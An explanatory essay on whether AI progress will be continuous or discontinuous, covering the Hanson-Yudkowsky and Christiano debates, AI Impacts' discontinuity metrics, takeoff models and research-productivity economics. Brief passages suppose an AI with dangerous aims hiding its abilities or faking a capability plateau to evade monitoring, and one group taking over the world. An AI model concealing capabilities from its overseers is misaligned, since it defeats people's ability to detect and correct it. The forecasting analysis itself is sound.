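# Continuous and discontinuous views of AI progress, and what each predicts about returns to effort

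## The debate over how suddenly AI will advance

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how suddenly it will advance. Gradualists, who hold the continuous view, expect many small steps, with each large advance following a slightly smaller one, so they consider past trends a fair guide to what comes next. Catastrophists, who hold the discontinuous view, expect a decisive part of the progress to come in a rare large jump, with nothing close to it beforehand. Their name refers to the suddenness, and a catastrophist need not expect a disaster, though the best-known one does. If gradualists are right, adding researchers, money and computers brings more progress fairly dependably. If catastrophists are right, years of extra work may produce no visible progress until one insight or threshold brings the jump.

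Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Effort is whatever goes into making progress, including researchers' time, money, experiments, computing power and research done by AI itself. Returns to effort are the additional progress that a given amount of extra effort brings. To measure progress, forecasters pick a metric, such as the speed of an aircraft, the cost of a calculation or the share of test questions a program gets right.

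Rechargeable batteries are a familiar example of continuous progress. A battery maker that hires more chemists can usually expect cells that hold a little more energy or cost a little less, and so can its rivals. Over a few decades, those small gains made electric cars practical, but no single year's batteries made the previous year's worthless.

The first atomic bomb is the standard example of a jump in technological progress. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times more potent. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, had a huge budget and tens of thousands of workers. Judged by the power of the explosives it could set off, it made no progress in 1943 or 1944, then all of it at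 once in July 1945. But other metrics, such as the stock of enriched uranium, showed progress well before the first test. Much of the debate over AI is about which kind of metric to watch.

### How the debate developed

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the question in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later collected the posts as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe such a business plan. He thought that only three bouts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world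 economy.

Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was as well placed as anyone to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team with a self-improving AI should fare differently.

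Yudkowsky thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart's software did not because they differed in how quickly their output turned back into an input. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would do this faster still. He expected a fast, local rise in capability, which he nicknamed "foom", over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in the words that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the debate. The two met in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's chronology in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Neither man changed his view much. After the 2011 meeting, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination in a few weeks.

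Hanson had tied his case to a forecast that digital copies of human brains would arrive before other kinds of AI. Machine learning then advanced quickly while brain copying did not, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, became a new spokesman for the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) restated some of Hanson's arguments and added his own, chiefly that people usually make a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself. The post also led writers to switch from talking about "fast" and "slow" takeoff to "discontinuous" and "continuous" progress, a change that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes.

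Both sides kept appealing to past inventions, so in 2015 Grace and AI Impacts began collecting cases in which a technology had leapt ahead of its trend. By April 2020 they had found ten clear leaps, each of more than a century's worth of progress (Grace, 2020). AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that AI in particular would jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published the day before Christiano's post, found none of them convincing but called the question open because many thoughtful people disagreed.

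On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote comments on a three-year-old post by Christiano, and the two then discussed it. The transcript appeared that November as one of several written exchanges involving other safety researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, found the direct conversation a little disappointing because the pair spent most of it looking for something to disagree about. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to end suddenly, so their forecasts looked alike until that point. Months later they bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Readers also moved a little towards Yudkowsky's view, with the median answer in one informal survey rising from five to seven on a nine-point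 scale where nine meant full agreement with him.

### The two positions

On the continuous view, weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds the first AGI. A cruder system is easier to build and nearly as useful, so somebody will build and use it first. Christiano argued in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is about the years before powerful AGI. He said fast-takeoff proponents must believe that something makes weaker systems radically less useful, but he could not see what. He granted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule, and said he would be persuaded by arguments about AI as strong as those that predicted a jump in explosives. He does not think self-improvement changes his conclusion, because an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Still, Alexander reports that Christiano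 gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

On the discontinuous view, a technology can develop smoothly and still have sudden effects. Yudkowsky conceded that every breakthrough has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He argued that historians will always be able to find some trend that stayed smooth, but that nobody could have used it to locate the threshold in advance. He expected no warning from the economy either. He thought world output would grow at about 5 per cent a year until everyone dies, because regulators keep half-finished technology off the market and an AI with dangerous aims would have reason to hide its abilities.

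A few writers reject the shared premise that AGI is an event worth timing. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no particular level of capability has special significance, that reaching AGI will not immediately affect the world, and that comparisons with nuclear weapons reliably lead to wrong predictions. This view is more thoroughly gradualist than that of Christiano, who expects the world to be going "crazy" well before AGI arrives.

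### How slow a "slow" takeoff is

Christiano preferred to call his own forecast "slow takeoff", a term that has misled people ever since. He predicted that world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, will double over a complete four-year period before there is any one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows at just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far beyond anything the world economy has sustained, and Christiano expects this to happen before growth reaches 100 per cent a year. A "soft" takeoff is also commonly described as the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

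Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled a "slow" takeoff in detail, considered the term a misnomer. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in his model goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The essay compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

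Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, in the sense that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. Christiano's comparison fixed the date at which superintelligent AI arrives, and gradual progress would cause more upheaval in the years just before that date than a sudden jump would. Yudkowsky instead counted forward from 2021. Someone who expects a jump may think superintelligence is reachable earlier, in which case the gradual path brings large effects later. Both claims hold under their own assumptions, so one can infer little from the term "slow takeoff" alone about how many years remain.

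### Why the answer matters

The speed of AI progress affects how much warning people will get. If progress is gradual, Alexander points out, it will become obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation is desperate, and people will have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. If progress comes in a jump, most people may still think AGI is thirty years away the day before it arrives, and any safety method will have to be ready without trial and error. Expecting a more gradual takeoff therefore gives people more reason to build the capacity to steer governments and companies, and less reason to perfect every technical detail in advance. Yudkowsky doubted that warning would help much. He wrote in 2021 that Covid had come in visible and fairly predictable waves, and the authorities had carried on at their usual pace.

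The debate also bears on whether one project can pull far ahead of the rest. Forecasters call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one group to take over the world. AI Impacts judged that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere, because otherwise the runner-up is never far behind. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and shrinks when information leaks and rivals can copy. He thought leaks were the main reason that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form. But steady progress may not rule out a runaway leader. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes how a group with a large enough lead in computing power could use its better systems to extend that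 lead without any single breakthrough.

For companies that build AI, the most immediate question is whether safety work on today's systems will carry over to later ones. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the earlier view, developers can prepare only by treating present systems with more caution than their power warrants, which was OpenAI's reason for initially withholding its language model GPT-2 in 2019. On the newer view, each system is practice for the next, and developers can learn by releasing it to the public. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), similarly assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and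 data, and concludes that its methods therefore need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems.

Critics thought OpenAI's conclusion was convenient. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued that the new statement pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A reply on MIRI's website complained that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous". An older worry applies even if progress is perfectly smooth. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people stop to check before crossing an obvious threshold, such as switching on a particle collider, but are more likely to take a long series of small steps without carefully evaluating any of them.

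Recent experience has not settled the debate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for learning by gradual release. A catastrophist could just as well point out that the old tests had not carried over to a new kind of model, and that OpenAI got a second try because it could recover from these failures.

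## What counts as continuous or discontinuous progress

Gradualists and catastrophists often misunderstand each other because "discontinuous" has at least four meanings. It can mean a literal break in a curve, an advance far ahead of the past trend, an advance that nobody could have predicted, or a lasting change in the rate of improvement. The same event can be discontinuous in one sense and continuous in the others.

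### A step or a steep slope

In mathematics, a quantity is discontinuous if it jumps from one level to another without passing through the levels between. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), an essay on AI safety, opens with two drawings of a cliff. One is a true step, and the other is a continuous curve that climbs very steeply. They look alike from a distance, but Kulveit considers them fundamentally different because the continuous curve implies that intermediate systems exist. For instance, there would be an AI that tries to deceive people but does it badly, and developers who kept testing for deception during training would find it before they encountered an AI that deceives well.

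No measurement can prove that progress was discontinuous, though, because records of progress consist of separate points, and one can always draw a steep enough continuous curve through them. The practical question is whether the intermediate systems last long enough for anyone to learn from them. A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined an algorithm that trains from nothing to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours, then to superintelligence in the next 24. This progress would be continuous, but the commenter thought it would offer none of the benefits Kulveit had listed. Kulveit replied that the developer would still choose whether to train past human level, and could stop if the monitoring was good enough. Another commenter objected that a dangerous AI might fake a plateau at about that level. Kulveit's argument therefore requires both continuous progress and people who can notice and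 react faster than the AI improves.

### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts uses a definition that one can apply to data. A discontinuity is an advance well above what the past trend would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which it came early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose the last data point, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800 units. That is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

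*discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value*

Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight, its discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, so the one in the earlier example is just short of large.

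Researchers also have to choose what kind of trend to extend. AI Impacts normally assumed either a straight line or exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. If the technology in the example had been growing by a third of a per cent a year, the same invention would be about 81 years early instead of 95. The choice can matter much more. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest warships using its usual curves, but none using a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

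When data are sparse or erratic, a new point can land far from the best-guess line without surprising anyone. A researcher at AI Impacts therefore judged whether each case clearly broke with an established trend, and the group calls those that did "robust" discontinuities. This filter is sensible, but it relies on one person's judgment.

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also makes them easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. If the old rate had been 40 units a year, going from 600 to 800 in five years would have been exactly on trend. If a metric doubles every year, a new system must land about a thousand times above the trend line to be ten years ahead of it. Such a field could go through a lot of upheaval without a single moderate discontinuity.

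### Changes of slope

The rate of progress can change permanently without any single advance standing out. According to AI Impacts, the land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time of the first jet-propelled car, then by 164, a 91-fold increase. But the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the average rate since records began. When AI Impacts instead treated the history as several straight lines, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

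A jump in progress and a change in its rate lead to different forecasts. A technology that jumps 95 years ahead of its trend stays 95 years ahead if it then resumes its old pace, but its lead keeps growing if it then progresses faster than before. Both changes can happen at once, as when the Egyptians began building pyramids far taller than any earlier structure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* treats the change in growth rate as "the more basic thing going on" in that case, and the first pyramid as just the start of it. When a jump happens, nobody can tell whether it is a one-off. AI Impacts generally waited for two jumps in a row before assuming that a trend had become faster.

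Writers on AI disagree about whether a change in the rate of progress counts as a discontinuity. If AI starts to improve AI, each step makes the next one a little quicker. AI Impacts wrote that this "would not strictly be a discontinuity" but could look much like one to people living through it. Sammy Martin, in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as discontinuous. AI Impacts and Martin could therefore agree on every detail of a forecast but disagree about whether to call it discontinuous.

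### Predictability and the dispute over names

People who ask whether AI progress is continuous often want to know whether the future will resemble the past, but that is a different question. A taxi meter moves in jumps, but after the first few a passenger can predict the rest. The spread of a new product through a population usually follows a smooth S-shaped curve, but nobody can tell from the early part where it will level off. For this reason, one blogger proposed in 2023 replacing "continuous" and "discontinuous" with "historical" and "ahistorical". In those terms, Christiano expects historical progress and Yudkowsky expects ahistorical progress.

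The new words don't specify which stretch of history to extend. Martin notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, which makes the Industrial Revolution part of the trend. But the Industrial Revolution also "exploded out of nowhere" on a scale of millennia, and someone who had extended only the previous century's growth would not have predicted it.

Other writers want to stop using the terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff". Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", so that nobody mistakes "slow" for a claim that AGI is far away. Raemon would also accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" but doubts that people will put up with the extra syllables. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, would rather discuss specific milestones than takeoff speeds, because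 people attach other beliefs to the terms, such as the belief that a slow takeoff makes AI much easier to keep safe.

### Speed is a separate question

"Speed" can mean the steepness of the progress curve or the calendar time that progress takes. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes these two meanings from each other and from a break with the previous curve. Progress can be fast or slow whether or not it is continuous.

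Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives two examples of continuous progress. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making AI, could produce only poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they could produce nearly photographic ones, and each paper in between had improved a little on the last. Rifles also improved without a sudden jump, but over many decades.

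The rate of progress after a discontinuity varies just as much. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the record for the highest temperature at which a known material conducts electricity without resistance. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. The first pyramids were more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in building height, but after the tallest was built, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

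### Smooth on one metric, sudden on another

Suppose an AI has to complete a 100-step task, and a single mistake means failure. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the task 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99 per cent per step it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who tracks errors per step sees steady improvement, while a customer who only cares about finished tasks sees a useless product become a good one. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI cannot go back and fix them, so it may understate how often an AI would finish a real task. *takes on takeoff* makes the same point about AI in general, that steady changes in computing power or investment can produce a sudden rise in accuracy on some task.

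Whether a past invention counts as discontinuous progress also depends on the metric. The first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, from the amount a worker gins in a day to the number of injuries. Anyone with enough freedom to choose the metric can find a jump, so AI Impacts ruled out contrived ones, such as the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household discovered a cheap shop.

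Both camps accept that progress will be smooth on some measures but not all. In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit expected some jumps, mostly "in dimensions which no one really cares about", and said the real disagreement was about the dimensions that matter. This helps narrow the dispute, but each side can still decide afterwards which dimensions mattered.

What counts as discontinuous also depends on whether one follows a single AI as it learns or compares one AI with the next. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people to build new systems that improve along much steeper curves than the old ones. His case does not rest on leaps within one system's training. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, whose developers rebuilt the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, rather than just training it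 more. Grace replied that she, too, usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one.

### Progress over time and progress per unit of effort

Most charts of progress have dates along the bottom. To find out what extra effort brings, one needs a chart with effort along the bottom instead. The two are related by a simple rule:

*progress per year = progress per unit of effort × growth in effort per year*

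Suppose an AI's test score rises by 5 points whenever its developer doubles the computing power used to train it. If the developer doubles the computing power every year, the score rises by 5 points a year. Now suppose that one year the developer multiplies the computing power by 16. That is four doublings, so the score rises by 20 points. The increase appears as a jump on a chart of scores over time, but a chart of scores against computing power shows the same 5 points per doubling as before.

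While the score was rising by 5 points a year, each gain took twice as much computing power as the one before. The score would have stopped rising as soon as the developer stopped increasing the computing power. Someone looking only at the dates could just as easily make the opposite mistake, concluding that progress was steady and would continue.

Kulveit draws the same distinction between real time and "learning effort spent", and says that the jump from AlphaGo to AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against effort. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists several things that could make effort surge, such as an advance in chip technology or a sudden influx of capital. A ban on large training runs could also cause a surge, since unused computing power would pile up until the ban ended. Any of these could produce a jump over time even if gradualists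 are right about returns to effort, and people who watched the supply of money and chips might predict it.

A catastrophist who expects a jump even when progress is plotted against effort makes a stronger claim. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson thinks capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, whereas MIRI's researchers think someone may invent a new kind of AI that works far better than today's. In that case, the old relationship between computing power and capability could no longer be used to predict progress.

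Plotting progress against effort can also show a jump that doesn't appear when progress is plotted against time. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that if an AI starts improving itself, its abilities could rise sharply while its computing power stays the same. They might still rise smoothly from day to day. A chart of ability against computing power would show a jump because it leaves out the AI's own research.

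### Martin's model of a smooth or sudden takeoff

Martin built a simple model in which one can adjust how suddenly self-improvement begins. It extends one from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of an AI's intelligence, *I*, depends on the effort that goes into improving it and on how strongly it resists improvement. The model assumes that this resistance falls in proportion as intelligence rises. A constant amount of outside effort, *c*, then produces exponential growth:

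*dI/dt = c × I*

Once an AI can improve itself, its own intelligence adds to the effort. In the sudden version, this contribution switches on in full when the AI reaches the level of AGI. Martin phases it in:

*dI/dt = (c + s × f × I) × I*, where *f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (I − I_AGI)))*

Here *f* is the share of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 as intelligence passes *I_AGI*, the level of AGI, and *d* sets how abruptly it rises. If *d* is infinite, the AI can't help improve itself at all until it reaches AGI, when *f* jumps to 1. With a small *d*, it can help a little long before AGI. When *d* is 0, the formula would give *f* = 1/2, so Martin set *f* to 0 by hand to represent a world with no self-improvement. A separate parameter, *s*, sets how powerful self-improvement is, so the speed of takeoff can vary independently of its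 suddenness.

With *d* at 0.5, the AI reached AGI at time 1.5 in the model's arbitrary units. In the sudden version, it reached AGI after time 2. Martin also tried a very powerful form of self-improvement, with *s* at 5, and rescaled the results to a world economy that doubles about every 23 years. In a smooth run, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. In the sudden run, it doubled twice at the usual 23-year pace and then in about one year "out of nowhere". Martin called the rescaling "irresponsible", and these were only the second settings tried, so the dates mean little.

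The smooth version reaches AGI sooner because Martin's comparison uses a smaller *d*, which lets the AI contribute before it reaches AGI, but keeps outside effort and the AGI threshold the same. The model can therefore show what follows from a smooth or sudden start, but not which is more likely. Even with *d* at infinity, Martin's discontinuity is a jump in the growth rate of intelligence, not in its level. With the settings from the second experiment, that rate rises sixteenfold when the AI reaches AGI. Since outside effort is constant throughout, all of the acceleration comes from the AI's own work.

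## What each view predicts when effort rises

Martin kept outside effort constant in his model, but governments, companies and charities mostly want to know what happens when they change it. Gradualists answer that more effort fairly dependably brings more progress. This treats three separate claims as one: that more effort never hurts, that each increase brings a visible gain, and that the gains are proportional to the effort. Only the claim about visible gains has much to do with continuity.

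### Never harmful, always visible, or proportional

Whether more effort can hurt depends on management as much as on technology. New staff need training, and a laboratory that triples in size in a year may get less done for a while. This can happen whether a field advances by small steps or by leaps. Economists usually leave this possibility out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a research equation in which extra researchers may duplicate one another's work but never slow research down.

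Continuity does support the claim about visible gains. If every large advance follows a slightly smaller one, some small step is usually within reach, and extra effort should soon achieve it. This isn't a proof, since a curve can be continuous and flat. The gain may also be too small to see. The AI in the earlier example gains 5 points with every doubling of computing power, so going from 100 units to 101 adds only about 0.07 points, which no test would detect. Gradualists can promise visible gains only when the added effort is large compared with a field's existing effort.

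Continuity does not make gains proportional, though. The same AI improves perfectly smoothly, but each further gain costs more computing power than the last.

Much of the dispute about effort is over whether a tenth of the spending needed for a result buys anything worthwhile. In September 2021, Christiano said that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards draw in more people, which is one reason to expect smoother progress in large fields. Yudkowsky agreed about the work but thought the gradualist conclusion needed further premises. For a result that costs $100 billion, he said, several groups must first be willing to spend $10 billion, and that $10 billion must already buy a lot of the benefit.

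### Two worlds with the same average

Two invented worlds give a sense of how much this matters. In world A, researchers make 100 small advances a year on average, each worth 0.1 units of progress. In world B, they make one advance a decade on average, worth 100 units. Advances arrive at random and independently of each other, and doubling effort doubles how often they arrive. If *r* is the number of advances a year and *s* the size of each, then:

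*average progress per year = r × s*

*standard deviation = s × √r*

*chance of no advance in t years = e^(−r × t)*

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year strays from the average.

| | Advances per year | Average progress per year | Standard deviation | Chance of five years without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 10 | 1 | practically zero |
| World A, effort doubled | 200 | 20 | 1.4 | practically zero |
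| World B | 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 61% |
| World B, effort doubled | 0.2 | 20 | 45 | 37% |

Doubling effort doubles average progress in both worlds, so a catastrophist can accept that more effort produces more progress on average. But in world B, someone who doubles the budget still has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no progress for five years.

A funder in world B would also find it very hard to learn from experience whether the money helped. In world A, a funder who compares the year before the increase with the year after will see an unmistakable improvement. In world B, a funder who compares the decade before with the decade after has a 39 per cent chance of finding no improvement. The comparison would need about 120 years on each side for the expected improvement to reach two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb for telling a real effect from luck.

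Real fields probably have both kinds of advance. Hanson thought that effective tools need a few key insights as well as thousands of small ones. If the two kinds are combined, progress looks smooth in nine years out of ten. Five smooth years would then be weak evidence about whether a jump is coming, because a run that long happens 61 per cent of the time anyway. A run without a jump would have to last 30 years before its probability fell to 5 per cent.

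In both the continuous and discontinuous cases, the model rests on assumptions that favor high returns to effort. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of advances, and that advances never become harder to find. Catastrophists have reason to doubt the first assumption, and there is a good deal of evidence against the second.

### Chance, thresholds and missing insights

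World B represents the view of a catastrophist who thinks of jumps as lucky finds. Past work doesn't bring a discovery any closer, so after nine years without one, the expected wait is still ten years. Doubling effort cuts that wait to five years.

A different kind of catastrophist thinks a jump comes when enough work has accumulated. Suppose it takes 1,000 researcher-years. Fifty researchers would get there in 20 years and a hundred in ten, so effort reliably produces the jump, but only if the funding lasts that long. A funder who supports fifty researchers and stops after 18 years has paid for nine-tenths of the work and has no jump. Unless somebody knows where the threshold is, those 18 years look just like a run of bad luck in world B.

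Yudkowsky often argues in terms of thresholds. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said that an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the intelligence of a system built on all 20. He pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance with only a little new AI technology. He also thought that a system just short of the threshold might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. If so, effort will surge just after the threshold, without the steady rise in spending that some people expected as a warning.

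The third possibility is that progress depends on an insight that adding people does not bring closer. In the September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky granted that some things take 20 or even 200 people, but added that "core researchers often don't scale well past 50". He gave no data for the figure. If he is right and the field already has 50 core researchers, hiring another thousand people leaves the expected wait at ten years and the chance of going five years without the insight at 61 per cent. The new recruits might still improve everything else, so the field could look productive the whole time.

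Tadepalli gives a reason to take this seriously. Standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. But Yudkowsky's limit of 50 seems to apply to a single group, and a funder could pay for ten. If the groups search independently, each has its own chance of finding the insight, so more effort helps again, as it does in world B.

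The history of cryptography suggests that independent groups can succeed, though wastefully. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Ralph Merkle had separately found a cruder method, and Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had found one in secret. The insight evidently did not depend on any one person, but much of the extra searching went into finding the same thing again.

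### Falling returns under smooth progress

Economists once took seriously the idea that gains are proportional to effort. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a fixed amount of research effort could sustain 3 per cent growth for ever, and twice the effort would give 6 per cent. In the mid-1990s Charles Jones pointed out that research effort had risen enormously while growth had not. He proposed that if effort stays constant, growth eventually fades to zero. Romer said in 2018 that he thought Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

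The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treated growth as the product of two things:

*growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers*

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers. As the OECD explains, that number is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage. A company that spends $100 million a year on research where scientists earn $100,000 counts as having 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs 400 and spends the rest of the money on equipment.

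Returns to research effort on computer chips fell even though progress was unusually smooth. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 per cent a year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so a researcher in 2014 contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, and each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

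Bloom and colleagues found that yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article critical of the paper's conclusion, reports these figures. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life saved as death rates fell, and found that research productivity dropped by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

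Tadepalli's equation separates two reasons why returns might fall:

*dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)*

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 per cent faster. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. To keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, research effort has to grow at *β/λ* times that rate. The chip figures imply that *β/λ* is about 0.2.

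Under the equation, permanently doubling effort makes the same sequence of advances arrive faster, and exactly twice as fast if no effort is duplicated. But later advances still take more effort than earlier ones, so if effort stays at its new level, percentage growth eventually slows again.

AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. These discoveries can't be made again, but AI that does research itself could offset this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

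### What counts as one idea

The most damaging criticism of the chip result is that it depends on what one idea is assumed to do. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same data can give opposite results. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because by 2014 chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster than in 1971.

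Bloom and colleagues measured progress as percentage growth for chips and crops but in years of life for medicine, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues noted that crop yields had also risen in a straight line. They argued that choosing the unit to match the historical pace of progress makes the yearly output of ideas roughly constant by construction. Any rise in the number of researchers must then show up as a fall in their productivity.

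In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They said their subject was exponential growth, which living standards in rich countries have depended on for more than a century. They argued that if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be harder still. They also asked whether anyone believed that as many researchers were working on chip density in 1975 as in 2005.

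The critics seem right that the paper cannot establish whether *ideas* have become scarcer. But a funder who wants the next doubling of chip density still needs to know how many researchers it will take, and that number kept rising. Returns to effort in AI can likewise fall steeply for someone who cares about the next doubling but rise for someone who cares about the absolute gain.

The researcher count is also open to doubt. Guzey and colleagues imagined ten geniuses who produce every advance in chips until Google hires them away. The industry replaces them with a thousand ordinary researchers at a fifth of the pay. Its wage bill rises 20-fold, and Bloom's method records a collapse in research productivity, although the only cause is that ten people changed jobs. The method uses wages to adjust for talent, but wages track talent poorly. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first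 computers, earned only 22 per cent more at Hewlett-Packard in 1976 than the average man with a four-year degree. If a few people supply most of the insights, as some catastrophists believe, spending is a bad measure of effort.

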